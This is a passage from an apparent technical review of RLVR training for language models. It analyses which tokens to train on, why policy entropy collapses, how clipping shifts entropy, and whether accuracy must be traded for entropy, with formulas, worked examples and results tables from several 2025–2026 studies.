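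*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the logits to the activations inside the network. It proves that, at every layer, the length of the gradient from one token lies between two multiples of $|w|(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the sampled token and $w$ is mainly the advantage multiplied by the probability ratio. The proof assumes that no layer shrinks or stretches a gradient beyond fixed limits. In the paper's measurements, the gradient over all the weights was also roughly proportional to $1-p$.

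In the blog post *Beyond the Fork* (2025), computer science student Fuyang Cui looked for confident mistakes by comparing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the stronger Qwen3-8B on more than 300,000 tokens of maths solutions. In a dense cluster of tokens, the smaller model had almost no entropy but diverged widely from the stronger one. These tokens were more common in wrong solutions, but many were formatting marks, so some of the disagreement is probably about style. Including these tokens in the loss wouldn't necessarily correct the mistakes, because RLVR can reinforce an alternative only after the model has sampled it.

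### Choosing tokens by gradient size

Entropy has another limitation as a guide to gradient size, which is that it ignores the advantage. If one of 16 responses is correct, its tokens have an advantage of +3.87, while those in the other 15 have about −0.26. A token in the correct response then has a gradient 15 times as large as an equally uncertain token in a wrong one. Lv and colleagues include this in their selection score:

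$$\delta_{i,t}=|H_{i,t}\,\omega_{i,t}|$$

Under DAPO, $\omega_{i,t}$ is the advantage multiplied by the probability ratio, or zero if clipping removes the token's gradient. The method, called GMTS, keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. In the example, a token with an entropy of 0.1 nats in the correct response scores as high as one with 1.5 nats in a wrong response. The rule therefore favours tokens from rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

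GMTS beat the entropy rule in all twelve comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.4 points, and full training in all twelve, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Any one of these differences could be chance, but a method would win all twelve comparisons against an equally good one only once in 4,096 tries. The advantage over the entropy rule was larger when training used fewer tokens. With only the top 10% of tokens, GMTS reached 40.89% with DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, three points more than the entropy rule and almost the same as full training.

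A further comparison on Qwen3-8B is less reliable. GMTS averaged 56.08% against 54.23% for the entropy rule, but Lv and colleagues took the entropy rule's score from Wang and colleagues' experiment. Lv and colleagues limited responses in their own run to 4,096 tokens, a fifth of the limit in that experiment.

Because GMTS uses entropy as a stand-in for the gradient, it still gives a low score to the unlikely token at a position with a 99–1 split. Replacing $H$ with $1-p$ for the sampled token would fix this with almost no extra computation, since training already computes that probability. But it may not improve accuracy, because a large gradient can come from a mistake as easily as from a useful correction.

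### Should training favour or restrain rare tokens?

Yang and colleagues consider the large gradients of low-probability tokens a problem. While training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles, they divided the sampled tokens into four groups by probability. Updating only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the model's predictions in almost the same way as updating on all tokens. The objective was to make every token with a positive advantage more probable, but a full update did this for slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75, because the gradients of less probable tokens outweighed theirs.

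They tried two remedies. The first multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so with $\alpha=0.3$ the rarest tokens keep about 70% of their weight and near-certain tokens keep almost all of it. The second updates the model first on tokens with a probability of at most 0.5, then on the rest. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the first remedy improved performance on the puzzles by 35.9% over plain GRPO, and the second by 38.5%. On maths, with Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

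Leaving high-probability tokens out of the loss made GRPO substantially worse on the puzzles, while Wang and colleagues left out most of the confident positions without harm. The results may differ because the two masks remove different tokens. At a position with a 70–30 choice, the entropy is 0.61 nats whichever token the model writes, so a mask based on entropy treats both tokens the same. A mask based on probability can drop the likelier token and keep the other, which removes much of the reinforcement for good choices that the model already prefers. The task and models also differ, so the experiments don't show which mask is more harmful.

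Huang and colleagues, by contrast, want to protect rare tokens. They argue that training wrongly eliminates words such as "wait" and "perhaps" when they appear in failed responses. Their method, Lp-Reg, trains on every token but adds a penalty at some positions. The penalty applies where the model sampled one of the least probable tokens in the batch and the response had a negative advantage. For Qwen3-14B-Base, it covers the least probable 1% of sampled tokens. It excludes tokens with less than 2% of the top candidate's probability, which Huang and colleagues treat as noise.

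Applying the same penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy didn't improve accuracy, and policy entropy collapsed after an initial spike. With the penalty on low-probability tokens and one update per batch, Qwen3-14B-Base reached 60.17%, compared with 57.51% for top-20% training. The lead was 1.8 points on Qwen2.5-32B, but with several updates per batch, top-20% training was 0.9 points ahead on that model.

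Early in training, the lowest-probability tokens included "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the high-entropy group consisted mostly of line breaks and common terms such as "sqrt" and "times". Wang and colleagues had found "wait" and "however" among the high-entropy words. But they averaged entropy for each word in a finished reasoning model, whereas Huang and colleagues looked at the most extreme 1% of tokens in a base model that had barely begun reinforcement learning.

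Restraining rare tokens and protecting them can have overlapping effects. In a failed response, the smaller weight Yang and colleagues give a rare token also weakens the push to make it even less likely, the same push Huang and colleagues want to counteract. The methods differ in successful responses, where the smaller weight also slows the reinforcement of a rare token that helped.

### Choosing tokens by their function

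A third approach classifies tokens by what a phrase does rather than by the model's probabilities. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines "Strategic Grams" as short sequences of words that guide the logical flow, for example by making a deduction, opening a new branch or going back. All other tokens, including calculations and formatting, count as execution tokens. According to Lv and colleagues, the resulting training method raises the advantages of the strategic tokens instead of discarding the others.

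An entropy rule and a functional rule treat a phrase such as "on the other hand" differently. The first word may be hard to predict, but after "on the other" the model is almost certain to write "hand". The entropy rule therefore keeps only the first word, whereas the functional rule keeps the whole phrase, and would do so even if the change of direction had become predictable. Including the last words probably makes little difference to the update, because their gradients are tiny.

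Selecting tokens by function also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which phrases count as strategic, and the list may not suit another subject or language. A wrong digit is an execution token by definition, even if it determines the answer. Two strategic phrases can also be interchangeable, just like "so" and "thus".

### Weighting tokens by how much they have changed

*Sparse but Critical* includes a training test motivated by the cross-sampling results. If accuracy depends on a few positions where the model changed, giving those positions more weight might improve training. The Qwen Pilot Team multiplied each token's advantage by

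$$w_t=1+s\left(\sigma(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t)-\tfrac12\right),\qquad\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ estimates how much the prediction has changed since the model sampled the current batch, and $s$ sets the strength of the weighting. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to tokens whose predictions have changed a lot, and a negative $\alpha$ gives more weight to those whose predictions have changed little. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each setting.

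| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 33.61% | 18.75% | 75.08% | 42.48 ± 1.35% |
| Favouring small changes | 35.90% | 19.90% | 78.97% | 44.92 ± 0.05% |
| Favouring large changes | 36.74% | 20.00% | 78.40% | 45.05 ± 0.79% |

The two settings favour opposite groups of tokens and finished 0.13 points apart, so the experiment gives no reason to think either group matters more. The team nevertheless takes the gains as support for the idea that a targeted set of tokens drives the improvement. Some of the gain the two settings share could also be chance, since three baseline runs with a spread of 1.35 points leave the baseline uncertain.

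The formula makes the result harder to interpret. A prediction that hasn't changed has $\mathrm{KL}_t=0$ and a weight of exactly 1 in both settings. With a positive $s$, the setting that favours small changes therefore does so only by lowering the weight of tokens that changed more. At the first update on each batch, no prediction has changed, so the method is identical to plain DAPO. The weights may also stay close to 1 in later updates. A token that has become 28% more probable, which is DAPO's upper clipping limit, has an estimated KL of only 0.033, so $\alpha$ has to be large before the weighting has much effect.

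The test also measures a different divergence from the one used in cross-sampling. $\mathrm{KL}_t$ compares the model with its version from a few updates earlier, while cross-sampling compares the finished model with the base model. The model's distribution at a position can move far from the base model's through many small steps without $\mathrm{KL}_t$ ever being large there.

### Where the gradient comes from and where the model changes

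Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy can show that their gradient is enough to reach a given accuracy, but not that the model learned only at those positions. Masking a token removes its own term from the loss, but the remaining terms can still change the prediction there through the shared weights. In a logic-puzzle experiment by Yang and colleagues, predictions for high-probability tokens changed more when the update used only low-probability tokens than when it used the high-probability tokens themselves.

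A mask also changes the training data for the rest of the run, because the model trains on its own responses. After the first update, the masked and unmasked models write different text, and the differences accumulate over hundreds of steps. Both the good result for the top 20% of tokens and the poor result for the bottom 80% in Wang and colleagues' experiment could therefore be partly due to the changed data. The bottom-80% run also had much lower policy entropy, so repetitive training data may have contributed to its poor result, along with the missing gradients.

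Training on a random 20% of tokens would be a useful control. Wang and colleagues compared several top shares, the bottom 80% and all tokens, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of choosing uncertain tokens from the effect of using fewer. With 32 problems per update, 16 responses per problem and 5,000 tokens per response, one update uses about 2.6 million tokens. A random fifth is still about half a million tokens, and its gradient points in the same direction as the full gradient on average. If the random fifth trained the model equally well, we could conclude little about entropy from the fact that 20% is enough.

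Comparing both trained models with the base model would show where the changes occur. One could run all three on the same text and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at every position, for the model trained on all tokens and for the one trained on the top 20% by entropy. If low-entropy positions changed about as much in both trained models, the changes there must come largely from gradients computed at high-entropy positions.

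## Why does policy entropy fall during training?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, and policy entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run. On average, 73% of the total fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. These runs had no KL penalty and used the default value of 0.2 for both clips. The objective had no entropy term, so the fall must be a by-product of how training changes the probabilities of individual tokens.

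### From logit changes to entropy

Suppose an update changes the logit of each token $j$ at one position by $\Delta z_j$. Under the softmax, the probabilities change, to first order, by

$$\Delta p_j\approx p_j\,(\Delta z_j-\overline{\Delta z}),\qquad \overline{\Delta z}=\sum_k p_k\,\Delta z_k$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The entropy $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$ changes by about $-\sum_j \Delta p_j\log p_j$. (Its derivative has a second term, $-\sum_j\Delta p_j$, but this is zero because the probabilities still sum to one.) Substituting the first formula gives a result that Cui and colleagues adapted from a 2025 article by Jiacai Liu:

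$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\,(\Delta z_j-\overline{\Delta z})=-\mathrm{Cov}_{j\sim p}(\log p_j,\ \Delta z_j)$$

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the tokens that were already likely tend to get the larger logit increases. Entropy rises if the larger increases go to unlikely tokens instead.

The size of $\Delta z_j$ depends on the algorithm. Let $A_j$ be the advantage of choosing token $j$ at this position, with an average of zero over the model's choices, and let $\eta$ be the step size. Then

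$$\text{plain policy gradient:}\quad \Delta z_j=\eta\,p_jA_j\qquad\qquad \text{natural policy gradient:}\quad \Delta z_j=\eta\,A_j$$

The plain version has the factor $p_j$ because the model rarely samples an unlikely token, so training rarely adjusts that token directly. The natural version removes this factor by scaling each step according to how much it changes the model's probabilities. It requires too much computation for most language model training, but Cui and colleagues use it as a guide to how PPO-style algorithms behave, since they also limit how far the probabilities move.

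The derivation treats the model as a table with a separate adjustable logit for every token at every position, whereas in a real model all positions share the same weights. The formula also assumes small steps. It does not account for changes in the text the model writes as it learns, which alter the positions over which policy entropy is averaged.

### A worked example

A model might have two possible tokens at some position, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, where the likely token always leads to a correct answer and the unlikely one never does. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the average reward is 0.8. The advantage is then +0.2 for the likely token and −0.8 for the unlikely one, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

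With the natural gradient and a step size of 0.1, the logits change by +0.02 and −0.08. Their average change is zero, so the covariance is

$$0.8\times(-0.223)\times 0.02+0.2\times(-1.609)\times(-0.08)\approx 0.0222$$

and the formula predicts a fall of 0.0222 nats. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives probabilities of 0.8155 and 0.1845, and entropy falls from 0.5004 to 0.4781 nats, a drop of about 0.0223. The plain gradient predicts a smaller fall of 0.0071 nats. The two versions always agree on the direction when there are only two tokens, but they can disagree when there are more.

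Now suppose the likely token is the one that always fails. The advantages become −0.2 and +0.8, and the formula predicts an entropy rise of 0.0222 nats. Direct calculation gives 0.0220.

Entropy rises only until the two tokens are equally likely. If training then pushes the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, entropy drops below its starting value. Correcting a mistake can therefore raise entropy at first but lower it overall.

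### Likely or unlikely, right or wrong

In actual training, each sampled token shares the reward of its whole response, which gives four possible combinations. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, work out the direction of each:

- A likely token in a right response becomes still more likely, so entropy falls.
- An unlikely token in a right response gains on its rivals, so entropy rises.
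- An unlikely token in a wrong response becomes rarer still, so entropy falls.
- A likely token in a wrong response loses probability to the alternatives, so entropy rises.

In their formula, a token counts as likely if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is about 0.61 in the example.

The table below shows the effect of the plain gradient at the same position, with token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but on a harder problem. The likely token now leads to a correct answer 30% of the time and the unlikely one 5% of the time, so the overall success rate is 25%. The advantage is +0.75 for a correct response and −0.25 for a wrong one. Entropy changes are in thousandths of a nat.

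| Sampled token and response | How often | Change from one sample | Contribution to the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, right | 24% | −6.7 | −1.6 |
| Unlikely, right | 1% | +26.6 | +0.3 |
| Unlikely, wrong | 19% | −8.9 | −1.7 |
| Likely, wrong | 56% | +2.2 | +1.2 |

Likely tokens in right responses and unlikely tokens in wrong responses lower entropy by about the same amount. However, likely tokens in wrong responses raise entropy, offsetting most of the effect of the unlikely ones, while almost nothing offsets the effect of likely tokens in right responses. Right responses therefore account for three-quarters of the net fall. In this calculation, their share always equals one minus the success rate, so it is largest when the model still fails most problems, as it often does early in training.

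Hao and colleagues argue that likely tokens dominate the updates because the model samples them more often. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument. But frequency alone can't lower entropy on average. If both tokens in the example succeeded equally often, each unlikely sample would change entropy four times as much as a likely one, but the likely token would appear four times as often, so the effects would cancel.

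For entropy to fall, likely tokens also have to lead to higher rewards than unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that this holds early in training because the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that its more probable responses are more often correct. Jin and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses a higher probability than incorrect ones. The covariance that Cui and colleagues measured was smaller on harder problems, where a response's probability is a poorer guide to whether it is correct.

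### How clipping changes the balance

Clipping removes some of these updates, mostly those on unlikely tokens, because the same logit change alters their probabilities by a larger ratio. Hao and colleagues found that most of the tokens clipped in the first ten steps of a GRPO run had low probabilities.

The upper clip applies only to tokens with a positive advantage, so it mostly removes updates on unlikely tokens in correct responses. Those updates would have raised entropy, so removing them lowers it. The lower clip keeps entropy higher because it mostly removes updates on unlikely tokens in wrong responses, which would have lowered entropy.

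Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the effect by making the rewards random. The advantages then have nothing to do with the tokens, so the covariance with reward vanishes and only the effect of clipping remains. Under the natural gradient, the change in entropy at a position is

$$\Delta H\approx c\,\Big[P_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)-P_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)\Big]$$

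where $c$ is a positive constant, $P_{\text{low}}$ is the total probability of the tokens below the lower limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over those tokens. $P_{\text{high}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit. For unlikely tokens, $-\log p$ is greater than $H$, so the first term raises entropy and the second lowers it.

If all tokens were equally likely, $-\log p$ would equal $H$ for each of them and both terms would be zero. Park and colleagues tested a model with freshly initialised weights, whose predictions are close to uniform, and its entropy stayed roughly constant under random rewards. Pretrained models make much less uniform predictions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps.

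With random rewards and both clips at 0.2, the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell, which means that the upper clip had the stronger effect. Removing the upper clip made entropy rise instead. The upper clip may have a stronger effect because a token's log-probability has to rise by only 0.18 to reach the upper limit, a ratio of 1.2, but has to fall by 0.22 to reach the lower limit of 0.8. Random rewards also lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

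Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with true rewards. Removing the upper clip again left entropy higher than in the standard run, and removing the lower clip left it lower. But this time entropy fell even without the upper clip, so clipping and the reward are separate causes of the fall.

The theory assumes a simpler optimiser than real training uses, so the group also tested single updates with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. They copied the 3B model and the optimiser's state after a first update, then ran the second update four ways, with neither clip, with each clip alone, and with both. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. Each clip moved entropy in the same direction whether or not the other was on.

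### Why entropy collapses in some runs and rises in others

The clip settings explain much of the disagreement between published runs. Cui and colleagues saw entropy collapse with the lower and upper clips both set to 0.2. Wang and colleagues used DAPO with an upper clip of 0.28 and reported rising entropy at uncertain positions.

Jin and colleagues compared several settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same training problems and four updates per batch. Before training, the model's policy entropy was 0.366 nats on a sample of 1,000 training problems.

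| Upper clip | Lower clip | Entropy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.539 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.047 |
| None | None | 0.067 |

Loosening the upper clip by 0.08 made the final entropy 30 times as high, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. Every change was in the direction Park and colleagues predict. The run without clipping had a final entropy between those of the first two runs because it lacked the lower clip, which keeps entropy up, as well as the upper one. A full DAPO run ended with an entropy of 0.479 nats.

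A loose upper clip doesn't guarantee that entropy will rise. Entropy still fell in Park and colleagues' run with true rewards and no upper clip. Their model and training setup differed from those of Jin and colleagues, and the effect of the reward may have been stronger.

Clipping has no effect when each batch gets only one update, so runs of this kind are another way to check its role. With both clips at 0.2, Jin and colleagues found that entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the looser upper clip, more updates made entropy rise faster. The extra updates amplify whichever trend the clips favour, although some of the difference may come from the larger number of steps.

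*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall on the same base model. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero, whether GRPO made one update per batch or eight. In the paper's main experiments, the methods with one update per batch used a learning rate almost three times that of the others. If the GRPO comparison used the same settings, the higher rate could explain why a single update per batch lowered entropy much further than in Jin and colleagues' run. Both results show that entropy can fall a long way without any clipping.

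The training data also affect how far entropy falls. When Jin and colleagues cut the training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, final entropy fell from 0.118 to less than 0.03 nats in runs with one update per batch. Training on a subset of similar problems usually ended with lower entropy than training on a random subset of the same size.

### Does the covariance predict the measured fall?

Cui and colleagues tested their formula by training Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with one update per batch. They treated each whole response as a single choice, computed the covariance among the responses to each problem, and averaged it over the batch. The covariance was large while entropy fell quickly and smaller once the fall slowed, and it stayed positive throughout.

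The paper's abstract describes the two quantities as matching exactly, but the experiment shows only that their curves have similar shapes. Many quantities change quickly at the start of training and then level off, so a similar shape is weak evidence of a causal link. The test also uses whole responses, with log-probabilities divided by length, whereas the derivation is about the candidate tokens at one position.

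A stricter test is whether entropy falls more at steps with a larger covariance. Jin and colleagues recorded both quantities at each step in five training setups, using the plain and natural versions of the formula. The rank correlations were generally small. The researchers suspect the optimiser is the reason, because the derivation assumes that each logit moves in proportion to its gradient, while AdamW rescales each weight's step using its past gradients.

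The optimiser may be part of the problem, but Park and colleagues' experiment shows that at least the clipping effects keep the same direction under AdamW. The covariance estimate is another likely source of error. The formula compares the candidate tokens at one position, but training samples only one token there. In practice, Cui and colleagues' token-level estimate compares each token's log-probability with the average over the whole batch.

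Suppose that average is −0.3 and two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Rewarding either one makes the choice less even, which lowers entropy slightly. The estimate wrongly predicts a rise, because both tokens have a log-probability of −0.69, which is below the average.

Hao and colleagues compare each token with its own position instead. The average log-probability at a position is $-H$, so they use $\log\pi+H$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability:

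$$\Delta H\approx-\frac{\eta}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}}\;r\,A\,(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the group of responses, $r$ is the probability ratio, $A$ is the advantage, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 for clipped tokens and 1 for the rest. At the even choice, $\log\pi+H$ is 0, so the formula correctly gives no first-order change.

The group compared both estimates with the true entropy change during GRPO training of three Qwen models. The covariance estimate had a Pearson correlation of at most 0.05 with the true change. The new estimate reached 0.39 to 0.42, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. A Pearson correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variance, so the new estimate is much better at ranking the changes than at predicting their size. It still assumes that the logits are independent, and it includes only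 the change in the sampled token's logit, not the opposite changes in the other tokens' logits.

Xu and colleagues added up a similar estimate over all tokens at each training step. The total was strongly negative in the first 50 steps, when entropy fell fastest, and approached zero as entropy levelled off. In a run with the looser upper clip, tokens removed by the upper clip had a positive estimated effect on entropy and those removed by the lower clip had a negative one, which agrees with the account of clipping above.

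Their formula contains $(1-\pi)^2$, whereas Hao and colleagues' formula reduces to $(1-\pi)$ when there is one update per batch. The extra factor doesn't change the sign of any token's contribution, but it shrinks the contributions of likely tokens, so the totals are less reliable than the signs.

### Which tokens drive the fall?

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the tokens with non-negative advantages, entropy ended at 0.015 nats, the lowest of all their runs on the full set of problems. When they trained it on only the tokens with non-positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.884. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two values were 0.028 and 2.180. Hao and colleagues found the same contrast.

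These experiments also change which clip applies. Training only on correct responses keeps the clip that lowers entropy and removes the one that raises it, while training only on incorrect responses does the reverse. Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch, so either clip could take effect.

The covariance formula also doesn't predict the rise in entropy in the runs trained on wrong responses. In the table for the harder problem, wrong responses lower entropy on balance, though by less than right ones. The lower clip could explain the mismatch. So could the shared weights, if many small reductions in the probability of likely tokens make the model less confident everywhere. Repeating the comparison with one update per batch would remove clipping as an explanation.

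Cui and colleagues conclude that a much smaller group of tokens, those with unusually high covariance, plays a dominant part in the collapse. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, their token-level covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens, but 3.1 for the top 0.2% and 5.7 for the top 0.02%.

The overall average is small because large positive and negative values nearly cancel. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute 0.006 to it, twice its value, so without them it would be slightly negative. This helps explain why methods that limit updates on fewer than 1% of tokens can make entropy rise instead of fall.

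The outliers are probably low-probability tokens in wrong responses, not high-probability tokens in right ones. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a token's log-probability can be above the batch average by no more than the average entropy, which was 0.25 to 0.37 nats at the start of the runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With eight responses per problem, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so a high-probability token in a right response can have a covariance of about 1 at most. A low-probability token in a wrong response can easily reach 5.7, for example with a log-probability of −6 and an advantage of −1. Huang and colleagues' penalty is meant to protect such tokens.

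A comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests that these outliers matter. Randomly dropping a small share of the positive-advantage tokens raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058 nats, while dropping the same share from among the high-covariance tokens raised it to 0.209.

Both groups of tokens can therefore lower entropy. Likely tokens in right responses each have a small effect, but there are many of them and little offsets their combined effect. Rare tokens in wrong responses each have a large effect, which the many likely tokens in those responses partly offset.

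## Does higher accuracy have to be paid for with entropy?

Cui and colleagues argue that RLVR trades entropy for accuracy at a predictable rate. In their runs, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in policy entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain, and by step 800 both figures had passed 90%. If the trade is unavoidable, a model that has used up its entropy can't improve further. But the fall in entropy may be a side effect that training could avoid without losing accuracy.

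### The entropy–accuracy law

The proposed law is

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each run. At zero entropy $e^H$ equals 1, so accuracy is $b-a$. Cui and colleagues interpret this value as the ceiling for that model and training data.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 20% when its entropy is 0.4 nats and 40% when its entropy is 0.1 nats. Solving for the two constants gives $a\approx 51.7$ and $b\approx 97.2$, so the ceiling is about 45.4%. Accuracy rose 20 points as entropy fell from 0.4 to 0.1 nats, and it can rise only about 5 more as entropy falls to zero.

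Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. With only two constants, the equation closely matched more than 200 measurements in maths and code. On Qwen2.5-7B, the constants stayed the same when the group replaced GRPO with RLOO or PRIME, which estimate advantages differently, but they changed with the training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants varied smoothly with model size, so the group suggests using small models to predict a larger model's accuracy ceiling.

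They also used the equation to forecast accuracy within a run. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted it to the first 36 steps, about 15% of training, and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The root-mean-square error was 0.9 percentage points for maths and 1.2 for code. At the final step, it was 0.5 for maths and 1.9 for code.

### What a good fit says about cause

These forecasts are easier than they look. The equation converts entropy into accuracy, so predicting accuracy at step 200 requires knowing the entropy at step 200 or assuming it will be near zero. Most of the improvement also comes early, with the average run making 76% of its gain in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, or 8% of training. If the forecasting runs were similar, less than a quarter of the gain was left to predict after 15% of training, which is under 5 points for a model that gains 20. Comparing the equation's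 forecasts with a forecast of no further change would show how much the equation adds.

The exponential form doesn't add much either. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 0.366 nats. Between 0.366 nats and zero, the curve departs from a straight line by at most 5% of the total gain, so accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the fall in entropy.

Two quantities can follow such a line without affecting each other. Suppose accuracy approaches a final value $R_\infty$ and entropy approaches zero, both at the same rate $k$:

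$$R(t)=R_\infty-c\,e^{-kt},\qquad H(t)=H_0\,e^{-kt}\quad\Rightarrow\quad R=R_\infty-\frac{c}{H_0}\,H$$

Accuracy is then an exact linear function of entropy, even if the two have nothing to do with each other.

Accuracy and entropy are probably related in RLVR, because reinforcing a likely token that leads to correct answers raises accuracy and lowers entropy. But correcting a likely token that is wrong raises both, at least at first. Testing whether accuracy depends on the drop in entropy requires changing entropy deliberately and measuring the effect on accuracy.

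### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed two methods that keep entropy up by limiting the updates on a few tokens. Both methods target tokens with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage, which the group estimated to lower entropy the most.

Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with a covariance between 1 and 5 and drops them from the loss. In a batch of 2 million tokens, that is 400. KL-Cov keeps every token in the loss but penalises the model for moving away from the policy that sampled the batch. The penalty applies only to the tokens with the highest covariance, the top 0.2% for the 7B model and the top 0.02% for the 32B model.

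The group trained two Qwen2.5 models on maths and tested them on seven benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reported average | Plain mean of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| 7B, clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
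| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| 32B, clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores, and the choice of average changes which method ranks first on the 7B model. On the 32B model, both methods beat GRPO and clip-higher by several points on either average. Clip-higher did well early in training but then became unstable and lost accuracy.

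With KL-Cov, the 32B model ended 6.4 points above plain GRPO on the reported average, using the same base model and training data. Switching between GRPO, RLOO and PRIME may not change the ceiling, but restraining a few hundred tokens per batch evidently raises it. Cui and colleagues likewise attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

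Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did, but it also made responses longer, and the extra length could explain part of the gain in accuracy. The group set entropy at different levels by changing how many tokens Clip-Cov drops or how strong the KL-Cov penalty is, and found no relationship between entropy and accuracy.

The gains also don't always carry over to other models. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The three methods scored 39.7%, 42.4% and 44.9% respectively on AIME 2024, but the order was reversed on AMC 2023, an easier competition, where they scored 92.1%, 87.4% and 86.0%. Their averages over these two benchmarks and AIME 2025 were within 0.6 points of each other.

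### Similar entropy, different accuracy

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of the law. They tried to keep the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its starting level of 0.366 nats throughout training by using an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards uncertain predictions. The bonus was active only while entropy was below this target, and its weight grew during that time and shrank otherwise.

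Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks still rose from 20.40% before training to 45.35%, while plain GRPO reached 44.99% with almost no entropy left. Under the law, a run that loses little entropy should gain little accuracy, but this one gained about 25 points.

Accuracy and entropy are only loosely connected across the other runs in the same study. The table lists ten of these runs in order of final entropy.

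| Training method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.30% |
| Entropy term added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.54% |
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.66% |
| Entropy bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.05% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.54% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96% |
| Entropy bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.35% |
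| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 43.96% |
| Only non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.70% |

Four runs ended near 0.2 nats, and their accuracy ranged from 43.05% to 45.66%. Accuracy varied even more among the three runs that ended below 0.02 nats. One of those three has the second-highest average in the table, so a model can do well after its entropy has collapsed. Neither Clip-Cov nor KL-Cov improved on plain GRPO here, although both kept entropy about ten times as high.

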